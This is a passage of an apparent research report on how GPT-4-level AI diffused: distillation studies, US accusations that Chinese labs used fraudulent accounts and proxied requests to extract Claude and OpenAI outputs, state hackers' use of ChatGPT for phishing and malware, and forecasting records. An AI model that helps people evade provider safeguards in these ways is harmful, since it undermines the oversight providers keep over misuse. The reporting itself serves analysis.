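In the version of distillation that Google researchers introduced in 2015, the student model learns at each step from the probabilities that the teacher model gave to all the possible answers. ChatGPT's users saw only the finished text, so outside developers had less information to train a student on. But a teacher can also help in other ways, such as grading the student's attempts or writing practice problems.

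Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for instance, distils its cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones. The disputes are about training on the outputs of a competitor's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of service. Toner stresses that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It can speed up or replace some stages of development, mainly producing training data, but the developer still needs a model good enough to learn from the answers.

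### The 2023 imitation experiment

In the spring of 2023, several university groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned three base models, with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which answer.

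The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On benchmarks, however, the imitation models were no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. The clearest example is Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. For this test, the researchers trained a second set of models on 6,000 similar questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote.

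| Model | No imitation | General conversations | Similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The narrow training therefore closed almost two thirds of the gap for the larger model, while the general conversations widened it.

The raters had responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA model without imitation training also used one 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT itself, on a second attempt, 83%. The imitation models had also picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone, but not the knowledge to support it. When the researchers tried GPT-4 as a judge, it favoured the imitation models in much the same way. This is another reason to use benchmarks rather than users' votes to date when other models matched GPT-4.

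Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from the main stage of training, and that a little fine-tuning mostly helps it use what it already has. Using a larger base model helped far more than fine-tuning on more conversations. But the experiment used only small models, a thousandth as much imitation data as a normal training run, and the simplest way of learning from a teacher model, which was ChatGPT rather than GPT-4. The researchers expected that a developer whose base model was as strong as a rival's could easily copy the rival's behaviour and avoid paying for human-written examples. By 2024 Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all had strong base models.

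### What worked later

Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, used about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text (text written by other models), over 2,500 times the largest amount in the 2023 experiment. Abdin and colleagues had models turn passages from books, websites and code into exercises and answer each one several times. They dropped exercises whose answers all agreed, because these were too easy, and exercises whose answers all differed, because these were probably too hard or badly posed.

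| Test | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.8% | 88.1% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.0% | 39.4% |

Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, one of its teacher models, in science and mathematics but answered almost none of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions correctly. Its score was so low partly because Microsoft trained it to decline questions it could not answer. Even so, its combination of strong skills and weak factual recall resembles the result of the 2023 experiment. Targeted training data can teach a small model a skill without giving it the factual knowledge of a large one.

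In January 2025 DeepSeek made distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions to reasoning problems. It also trained one Alibaba model by trial and error alone (reinforcement learning), without R1's solutions, which allows a fair comparison of the two methods.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
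| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama 70B, distilled from R1 | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |

On AIME, the distilled model scored 26 points higher than a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, and it probably cost much less to train. The distilled models had the advantage of training on R1's full reasoning, and they started from good base models. One of these, Llama 3.3 70B, was at GPT-4's level before DeepSeek fine-tuned it. These results are strong evidence that distillation can spread a new reasoning skill quickly, but weaker evidence about how anyone reached GPT-4's level in the first place.

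Meta found a limit to this method. Its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved a lot when they trained on code written by the larger 405B model, but the 405B model did not improve from training on its own code until Meta ran the programs and fed back the errors. When Meta released the 405B model in July 2024, it also changed its licence to let others train their models on Llama's outputs. Any developer could then train on the outputs of a GPT-4-level model without breaking OpenAI's rules.

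### The accusations against Chinese developers

In January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 became famous, OpenAI said publicly for the first time that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that they had investigated several companies, including DeepSeek, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect outputs from American models and had hidden the origin of their requests by sending them through third parties.

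Anthropic gave more detail eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It based this attribution on internet addresses, payment methods, the timing of requests and account data that matched the public profiles of Moonshot staff. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces the kind of worked solution that made the R1 students so good.

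DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could not have replaced its main training. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens each, they would be about a hundred-thousandth of the 14.8 trillion tokens in V3's main training run. But they would equal a tenth of the 1.5 million examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3. Anthropic does not date this campaign, so it may have been for a later model.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and calls distillation the core of their strategy. The agencies also object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out the cost of the data it obtained through distillation, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American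 models, CISA warns* (2026) also reports. They think the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns but, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, they do not claim that it directed them.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs in training supports the ministry's point about American companies. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and in July 2026 several researchers objected that American officials had offered no evidence for their claims about its Kimi K3 model (Shen,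 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). On 30 September OpenAI directly accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. This would explain why V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT, which many users took as proof of copying. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, reads a DeepSeek paper as describing the use of external data for R1, but such data was not necessarily collected deliberately from OpenAI.

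### What the accusations mean for GPT-4's level

Most of the evidence concerns models well beyond GPT-4. Anthropic's disclosure covers coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning, and OpenAI's latest claims concern attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of its newest models. Of the Chinese models that matched GPT-4 in 2024, the agencies name only DeepSeek-V3, released that December. They say the campaigns as a whole had begun by late 2024. The Next Web reports that the accusation against Alibaba concerns late 2025, more than a year after Qwen2.5-72B was released. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* reports that the agencies list GPT-4 among the models Chinese companies distilled. Earlier distillation is therefore possible, but no published evidence links it to the first Chinese models that matched GPT-4.

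Documents from China are better evidence that the practice was common, because they do not come from the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other records, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to train Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. Both projects improved on existing models, so neither shows how Alibaba built Qwen2.5-72B.

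It is also unclear how much distillation helped. One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Lambert thinks it probably explains a large part of how open models keep up, but less so as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Toner doubts that it was the primary factor. Training the same model with and without the disputed data would test its effect, but only the accused companies could do that, and they have published no such comparison. A lawsuit might bring out more evidence, but a Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (*AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026) that American companies chose to lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

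### What followers could not have done without

Published research was the only channel that every follower needed. All of them, like OpenAI, built on Google's Transformer, which even a rich company would probably have needed years to rediscover. Not every follower needed access to GPT-4's outputs. Meta describes making Llama 3's synthetic data with its own models, so a downloadable model that matched GPT-4 would probably have appeared in July 2024 even if OpenAI had blocked all distillation. It is less certain whether Chinese developers needed distillation, but it more likely saved them months of data preparation than determined whether they succeeded. Experienced staff and GPT-4's example also saved time, most of all for the first companies to match GPT-4.

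Developers could limit some of this spread, though only for later models. OpenAI had already stopped publishing its methods by the time of GPT-4, and Meta or DeepSeek could do the same, but nobody can recall a paper or a set of weights that others have copied. Companies can also make distillation harder by banning accounts and hiding a model's reasoning. Anthropic claims that new safeguards have cut the data taken from its models by 90 to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The article's anonymous sources say that the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. One company's safeguards may therefore achieve little unless its competitors adopt them too. Employers have even less control over what their staff know. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most agreements that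 bar engineers from joining a competitor.

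## How states far from the frontier obtained GPT-4-level AI

Russia, Iran and North Korea have no developer near the frontier and little access to advanced chips. They seem to have obtained GPT-4-level AI mainly from American and Chinese companies. By December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release, a Russian company had adapted a Chinese model to roughly GPT-4's level. Another Russian company may have trained an equally good model by March 2025, but the evidence comes from the company's own tests. Iran and North Korea have used other countries' models, and there is no evidence that either has trained anything comparable.

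### Russian use of foreign models

On 11 December 2024 the Russian financial group T-Technologies announced T-Lite and T-Pro, two downloadable models for Russian-language work. It based both on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, then less than three months old, saying it saw no point in building expensive models of its own when it could adapt the best on the market (T-Technologies, 2024).

T-Pro has 32 billion parameters. According to *T-pro-it-1.0*, the model's description page, T-Technologies continued Qwen's training on 100 billion tokens of mainly Russian text, and then on 40 billion more that included instructions. Two short tuning stages of a billion tokens each followed. By the usual rule, the two long stages took:

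6 × 32 billion × 140 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about one eight-hundredth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. Alibaba had already paid for the rest.

T-Technologies tested T-Pro on MERA, a set of Russian-language tests scored from 0 to 1. T-Pro scored 0.629, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.642. Since GPT-4o is stronger than the original GPT-4, T-Pro was probably close to GPT-4's level in Russian. But extra training on Russian raises MERA scores. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the team that builds models for Sber, Russia's largest bank, reports a score of only 0.59 for Llama 3.1 405B, which clearly beat GPT-4 on English benchmarks. T-Pro may therefore have been weaker than GPT-4 at tasks outside Russian.

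The large foreign models that Yandex, the Russian search company, began hosting in 2025 much more clearly reached GPT-4's level. Yandex made Alibaba's Qwen3 235B available for immediate use on its cloud platform on 3 July, and added OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b on 6 August, a day after its release. A July 2025 version of Qwen3 scores about 20 points more than the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. Russian companies could then use a model well above GPT-4's level on Yandex's servers, where neither Alibaba nor OpenAI could cut them off. *Common instance models*, the platform's catalogue, now also includes DeepSeek V3.2.

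In the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models accounted for only 54% of the tokens processed on the platform, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), which cites the business daily Kommersant. Qwen accounted for 21.2%, DeepSeek for 13.5% and gpt-oss for 7.5%, a combined 42%. The platform's head said that use of Chinese models had grown more than fivefold in a year. These figures cover one platform for business customers, so they don't show what the Russian state uses.

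Yandex's assistant, Alice AI, was more popular among the Russian general public than DeepSeek or ChatGPT. *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (www1.ru, 2026) reports shares of 67% for Alice AI, 29% for DeepSeek and 7% for ChatGPT in the first quarter of 2026, using figures from the analytics arm of the mobile operator Beeline. The shares total more than 100%, presumably because some people used several services.

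It is harder to say when Russians first used GPT-4 itself. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, but users can disguise their location, and some probably did so in March 2023. The earliest documented users are hackers. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft stopped five state-linked groups from using OpenAI's models. Market Realist lists them as one Russian (Forest Blizzard), one Iranian (Crimson Sandstorm), one North Korean (Emerald Sleet, also known as Kimsuky) and two Chinese. It is not clear whether they used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT.

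### Sber's GigaChat

Sber introduced GigaChat in April 2023 and Yandex introduced YandexGPT in May, but neither was close to GPT-4 at first. Dubow (2025) reported in *The Moscow Times* in January that a Russian model had reached 80% on MMLU, over a year after American models had done so. GPT-4 had scored higher 22 months before the report.

Sber's first plausible match is GigaChat 2 MAX, from March 2025, a closed model. *GigaChat Family* compares it with a small open-weight GigaChat and with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The GPT-4 scores below come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports:

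| Test | GPT-4 | GigaChat 2 MAX | Small open GigaChat | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 86.0% | 65.0% | 71.0% |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 87.1% | 37.8% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 92.0% | 95.6% | 77.4% | 89.5% |
| MATH | 52.9% | 77.3% | 39.3% | 70.4% |

The small Qwen model easily beats GPT-4 on HumanEval and MATH but is 15 points behind it on MMLU, so MMLU is the better basis for comparison here. If Sber's figure is right, GigaChat 2 MAX is less than half a point behind GPT-4 on MMLU.

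Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, doubted the scores of Sber's closed models in *Import AI 417* because they seemed "wildly high" next to those of the open model, citing the jump on HumanEval from 38% to 87%. That jump is less suspicious than it looks, because the open GigaChat uses only 3.3 billion parameters for each token and even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scores 85%. A better reason for caution is that the GigaChat team admits outsiders cannot replicate or verify its closed models' results, because the training data is private.

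GigaChat 2 MAX also scores 0.67 on MERA, above GPT-4o and just below DeepSeek-V3's 0.677. But MERA is not independent of Sber. Alena Fenogenova is first author on the paper that introduced MERA and also worked on GigaChat's evaluation. The leaderboard is on the website of the AI Alliance, a Russian industry group that a senior Sber executive speaks for.

Some of the lead on MERA may also come from training for its particular tasks. On ruModAr, an arithmetic task, GigaChat 2 MAX scores 0.963 and GPT-4o scores 0.729. The small open GigaChat also scores higher than GPT-4o on this task, at about 0.85, even though it is much worse at mathematics in general. On MaMuRAMu, a set of exam-style knowledge questions, GPT-4o is slightly ahead of GigaChat 2 MAX.

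In November 2025 Sber published the weights of a much larger model, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, which let outsiders test it. The developers' page, *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning* (salute-developers), claims that they trained it from scratch "without relying on foreign base weights". *Europe’s largest open-source AI release* (Business Report, 2025) repeats the claim but seems to be based on Sber's press material.

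GigaChat 3 Ultra is very similar in size to DeepSeek-V3. It has 702 billion parameters, of which 36 billion are active, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion and 37 billion. Using the 14 trillion training tokens given in SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a product listing, its training compute was:

6 × 36 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a seventh of GPT-4's total and slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's. The resemblance suggests that Sber followed DeepSeek's published design, but it probably did not start from DeepSeek's weights. The total sizes differ, and in Sber's own tests the next version, GigaChat 3.1, scored 79.9% on MMLU, compared with 87.5% for a DeepSeek base model of similar size. A model built from DeepSeek's weights would be unlikely to lose that much ability in further training.

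GigaChat 3.1's score of 79.9% also makes Sber's earlier claim for GigaChat 2 MAX harder to believe. A year before, Sber had reported 86.0% for that model, six points more than its new flagship scored. Fine-tuning might explain part of the difference, since the 86.0% is for a fine-tuned model and the 79.9% is for a base model, but it barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams.

According to the model page *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the base version of the model Sber released in July 2026 scores 85.3% on MMLU, about a point less than GPT-4's base model scored more than three years earlier. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, GigaChat 3.1 scored 83.8%, slightly more than the 83.1% that Anthropic quoted for GPT-4 in 2024. Version 3.5 scores 87.5%.

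Two other results suggest that the finished GigaChat models are better than the base-model scores imply. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) gives that model a score of 0.712, which ranked 22nd on the leaderboard in March 2026. IT Brief UK reports that GigaChat 3.5 Ultra came close to DeepSeek 3.2 on several measures in Sber's internal tests. So Sber has very likely trained a GPT-4-level model by now, but it could have done so as early as March 2025, if its own closed tests are accepted, or as late as July 2026, when it published a model with clearly competitive scores.

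### Yandex's claims

Yandex's claims are even harder to check. In October 2024, Yandex said that YandexGPT 4 Pro was nearly as good as GPT-4o at tasks such as answering open-ended questions. If so, Yandex reached the original GPT-4's level on this kind of task 19 months after GPT-4's release. But style is most easily mistaken for ability in open-ended answers, and Yandex chose the comparison itself.

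Secondary sources disagree about how the next model, YandexGPT 5 Pro, performed in Yandex's tests. systems-analysis.ru's *YandexGPT (language model)* reports that it matched GPT-4o in 64% of tasks, whereas LLM Reference (2026) reports that it beat GPT-4o in 54% of cases and gives 64% as the figure for a comparison with Qwen 2.5 32B. In October 2025, Yandex's *Alice, what's new?* (2025) claimed that Alice AI outperformed all other models available in Russia in several everyday categories, such as education and household tasks. That comparison may exclude the strongest American models, which their owners do not officially offer in Russia.

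It is also unclear how much of this Yandex built itself. The GigaChat team, which competes with Yandex, complains that the company does not disclose how it designs or trains its models. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a given YandexGPT model began with Yandex's own weights or someone else's.

### Iran

Iran unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform on 15 March 2025, two years after GPT-4's release. According to Iran International, its designers want it to keep working when the country's internet connection fails, so Iran must run the models on its own machines rather than depend on a foreign service. The government planned to test the platform during 2025, open it first to experts and selected companies and then to the public, and release the final version in March 2026.

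Official accounts disagree about where the models on Iran's national AI platform came from. CISTC's *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements* says that Iran developed the platform "entirely using indigenous technologies". But in CISTC's *Iran to launch open-source AI platform with government support*, Vice-President Hossein Afshin describes a strategy of adapting successful global models to Iran. Afshin's version is more believable because it is less flattering and describes a much cheaper route. He does not name the models, and neither account gives benchmark scores.

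A lack of money was probably not the only reason Iran took this route. Iran allocated $115.6 million to AI research and development in early 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap*, which cites Iranian state television. This is slightly more than the reported cost of training GPT-4 and about twenty times what DeepSeek said it paid for its final training run. But $100 million of it was loans, the money had to cover many projects, and American export controls make it hard to buy enough chips for a large training run.

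Iran was probably running downloaded models on its own computers by March 2025. It is unknown whether any of these models was at GPT-4's level, although by then anyone could download one that was.

### North Korea

Most of what outsiders know about North Korea's use of AI comes from companies whose services its hackers used. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that Kimsuky, an espionage group, had used language models to find experts on North Korea's defence and nuclear programmes and to write phishing messages, according to NK News. *The Offline Turn*, a pseudonymous analysis of North Korean hacking by cyberwarrior76, recounts that the group also used the models to research known software flaws and get help with scripts.

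OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, so North Korean users must have disguised their location or worked from abroad, which also makes them hard to identify. *Cyber threat actors* (OpenAI, 2025) describes bans on accounts "potentially associated" with North Korean groups. Their users had researched hacking tools, malware and cryptocurrency targets. OpenAI (2025) also banned accounts whose users were preparing fraudulent applications for remote jobs. The methods resembled known North Korean schemes, but OpenAI could not determine the users' nationality or location. In another case study, OpenAI could not confirm the origin of a group of Korean-language accounts whose users were developing malware. News coverage, such as Daum's *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*, was often less careful.

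OpenAI began offering GPT-4o to free users in May 2024, so anyone still using ChatGPT in 2025 almost certainly had access to GPT-4-level AI. If OpenAI's tentative attribution is right, North Koreans had access to it through ChatGPT by February 2025, and perhaps a year or more earlier.

The evidence that North Koreans also run downloaded models is much newer. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported that a server Kimsuky used to control its attacks held three programs for running language models locally. One contained digital keys that it creates only when first started, so the hackers had started it at least once. Another had a database for answering questions about a collection of documents. Kimsuky had also gathered software for building AI agents and saved Korean-language tutorials on the subject.

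Genians' published findings do not show which models Kimsuky ran. The three programs work with anything from very small models to large ones, so finding them does not prove that Kimsuky had GPT-4-level AI. By 2026, however, even some models that the hackers could download for free and run on an ordinary computer scored higher than GPT-4 on broad benchmarks. cyberwarrior76 considers the findings credible but stresses that nobody besides Genians has confirmed them.

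Genians found neither the large datasets nor the output files that training a model would have left behind, and concluded that the group was still learning how to use existing models. According to cyberwarrior76's summary of an account by the security company DTEX, North Korea opened an AI research centre with about 90 specialists in March 2025. The centre is said to be for making phishing material and hacking tools, and there is no evidence that it has trained a language model.

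### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates had money and access to advanced chips, but it did not quickly match GPT-4 by training its own model. In September 2023, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. Training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek later used to train V3, which passed GPT-4. Falcon scored only about 70% on MMLU, the same as GPT-3.5. The country's main problem in 2023 was therefore probably its methods and data rather than a lack of chips.

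Emirati developers later built on Chinese weights too. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5 32B. Its developers claimed it rivalled much larger models in mathematics, but researchers at ETH Zurich objected that its training data overlapped with the test problems. In December 2025 the university published K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that it says it trained from scratch and rates above Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If both claims are right, the Emirates had its own GPT-4-level model 33 months after GPT-4's release.

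### Dates and lags

The table gives the earliest date for which there is reasonable evidence. Actual use may have begun earlier.

| State | Using a service | Running downloaded weights | Training its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | February 2024, model unknown | December 2024 (probable); July 2025 (clear) | March 2025 (Sber's own tests); July 2026 (weights public, mixed result) |
| Iran | February 2024, model unknown | March 2025, models unknown | No evidence |
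| North Korea | February 2024, model unknown; February 2025 (probable) | August 2026, models unknown | No evidence |
| United Arab Emirates | About March 2023, through OpenAI's paid service | September 2025 | December 2025 (developer's claim) |

For downloaded and self-trained models, the lags in months are:

| Event | After GPT-4 | After Llama 3.1 405B | After DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Technologies releases T-Pro | 21 | 5 | Two weeks earlier |
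| Sber's GigaChat 2 MAX | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Iran unveils its platform | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Yandex offers Qwen3 235B | 28 | 11 | 6 |
| K2 Think (UAE) | 30 | 14 | 8 |
| Sber's GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 40 | 24 | 19 |
| Genians reports Kimsuky's local models | 41 | 25 | 19 |

For states that relied on downloaded weights, much of the delay was the 16 months between the release of GPT-4 and that of Llama 3.1 405B, the first downloadable model that clearly matched it. T-Technologies, a Russian company, released T-Pro less than five months after Llama 3.1 405B and less than three months after the Qwen model on which it was built. These months are an upper limit on the further delay, because any Russian, Iranian or North Korean organisation with a suitable server could have privately run Llama 3.1 405B within days of its release.

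The long lag for North Korea is the least reliable, because it is measured to the date a security company published its findings. Kimsuky may have installed the software months before, and other parts of the North Korean state could have run better models earlier. The Iranian date may instead be too early, because officials had an incentive to show a working platform as soon as possible and gave no test results to prove what it could do.

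### Documented effects

A state can have a GPT-4-level model without gaining much from it. The clearest effects are in North Korean cybercrime, where AI has helped relatively unskilled people do work they could not otherwise have done. According to cyberwarrior76, the security company Expel found that hackers who could not write code themselves took about $12 million in three months with AI's help. Anthropic found that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to get and keep remote programming jobs they were otherwise unqualified for.

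These benefits came from models on American companies' servers, often better than the original GPT-4. They are also modest compared with the rest of North Korea's hacking. The country stole a record $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but nobody has shown how much of that depended on AI. As of February 2026, Google's analysts had not seen any state's hackers gain a fundamentally new capability from AI.

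Recorded Future (2026) judged that AI almost certainly made Iran's military, cyber and propaganda operations faster, larger and more effective in the first half of 2026. It also concluded that Iran's resilience did not depend on having the most advanced systems. The judgement covers all kinds of AI, so it can't show how much a GPT-4-level language model contributed.

Most documented use in Russia is commercial. Yandex's figures show that businesses pay for both Russian and Chinese models, but not whether those businesses became more productive. Military and intelligence agencies have little reason to publish what they use. If they use an American service, its owner may notice and report it, as OpenAI did in 2024, but no outside company sees what they do with a downloaded model on their own computers. The lack of public evidence for such use is therefore only weak evidence that it is rare.

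## What forecasters expected, and how they did

Anyone who assumed in March 2023 that GPT-4 would spread at the same pace as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have expected a downloadable model of equal ability in about February 2025. Llama 3.1 405B came out seven months earlier. Users of forecasting websites came closer, but most of their surviving forecasts seem to date from when the answer was already fairly clear. Such a model arrived early because a rich company trained one of this size and published the weights, which few people had predicted.

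### The precedent of GPT-3

In December 2022, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Ben Cottier finished *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study of GPT-3's spread. He examined nine models, including GPT-3. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind made the first model to surpass it, Gopher, seven months later. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 and share the result, came 23 months after GPT-3.

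Both figures need some adjustment before they can be compared with GPT-4's. DeepMind had Gopher by December 2020 but published nothing about it until December 2021, about 19 months after GPT-3. Meta gave OPT-175B's weights only to researchers it approved, hundreds to thousands of people by Cottier's estimate. The model was also about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, which only just met his standard for equal performance. He later said he would probably no longer count it as a successful copy. In mid-November 2022 he was 90% confident there was still no clearly better model that anyone could download immediately.

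| Milestone | Months after GPT-3 | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival finishes the first better model | 7 (Gopher) | Unknown, under 12 |
| That model becomes public | About 19 | 12 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Outsiders can get the weights of a roughly equal model | 23 (OPT-175B, on approval) | 13 to 16 |
| Anyone can download a clearly better model | More than 29 | 16 (Llama 3.1 405B) |

GPT-4's lags are shorter in every row where both figures are known. Gopher's 7-month lag is shorter than Claude 3 Opus's 12 months, but the two aren't comparable because Gopher's lag is measured to the model's completion and Claude 3 Opus's to its announcement.

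Delays in publication also distort the comparison. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Without those delays, the lag between the papers would have been 19 + 4 − 9 = 14 months, not much longer than the 12 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The first rival may therefore have taken about as long to match GPT-4 as to match GPT-3, and the big change was in how soon outsiders got the weights.

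Cottier ranked access to computing power as the main barrier and expertise as the second. He estimated that the total cost of computation was 16 times the cost of salaries for a typical project (90% interval 3 to 81), and 31 times the cost of gathering the raw text for GPT-3 (7 to 97). Both ratios are very rough. He also estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, largely because OPT-175B used newer chips.

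GPT-3 was a misleading precedent for the cost of matching GPT-4. The first company to share a model equal to GPT-3 had waited until the price of making one fell to a seventh. Meta's first GPT-4-level model took almost twice GPT-4's compute, whereas a forecaster relying on the GPT-3 precedent would have expected a much cheaper model.

The developers of all nine models published details of their designs and training, and Cottier thought this significantly accelerated the spread. He estimated that knowing GPT-3's training settings saved developers who copied the model about 8% of the computing cost. OpenAI withheld such details for GPT-4, but open-weight developers still caught up at least seven months faster than they had with GPT-3. Publicity may partly explain this. Cottier considered it the most important factor accelerating GPT-3's spread, and GPT-4, released just after ChatGPT became famous,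 received much more.

### How Cottier's predictions turned out

Cottier described his predictions as low to medium confidence. The main ones relevant to GPT-4 were:

| Prediction in late 2022 | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and DeepMind will publish less about their language models | 70% | Right |
| Google will release fewer of its best language models | 65% | Hard to score |
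| For five years, some developer that can match the best results within a year will want to spread them | 70% | Right so far |
| About 20 more developers will make a GPT-3-like model by August 2024 | None given | Probably too low |
| Future leading models will be at least as hard to copy as GPT-3 | None given | Right about cost, wrong about time |

OpenAI confirmed the first prediction within four months, when it released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, data or training method. Google also became less open. It had published the details of its large models in 2022, but it did not disclose the training compute of Gemini Ultra, so Epoch AI had to estimate it.

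The prediction about Google's releases is hard to score because Google had little room to become more restrictive. It had already withheld the weights of PaLM and LaMDA, its main language models of 2022. It also withheld Gemini's weights, which is consistent with the prediction but barely tests it.

The third prediction is the most impressive. Cottier expected that developers without the best models would keep demanding access, and that some richer developer would be willing to provide it. He named Meta as a candidate, while noting that it had taken two years to match GPT-3. Meta took 16 months to match GPT-4, longer than the year he allowed, but Llama 3.1 405B was only about a month behind the frontier when Meta released it. Epoch AI's later averages, which put open-weight models three to four months behind the frontier, also fit his prediction.

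About ten developers had made a GPT-3-like model by August 2022. He thought falling computing costs would allow about 100 more to do so within two years, but lowered his estimate to 20 because he expected few of them to have the expertise. That estimate looks low, though nobody seems to have counted GPT-3-like models in the same way since. By the end of 2024, 18 organisations had models that users ranked above GPT-4, a much higher standard than GPT-3, although some of these organisations had only adapted other developers' weights.

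### Metaculus

The forecast that best matches the original GPT-4 comes from Metaculus, a website where users estimate the probability of future events. *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) opened on 28 September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release. Users estimated the chance that a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 1 January 2025. Metaculus resolved the question as "yes" on 23 July 2024, five months before the deadline, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

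The 108 forecasters' final probability was 99%. Anyone could have given that figure after reading Meta's benchmark results, so it doesn't show foresight. A better test would be their probability in October 2023, when the best downloadable model was still Llama 2 70B, which was far below GPT-4's level.

A second question had a deadline two years later. The 63 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* also finished at 99%, but their collective score contains some information about what they thought before. Metaculus gave the community a baseline score of 22. For an event that happens, the baseline score is

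100 × (1 + log₂ p)

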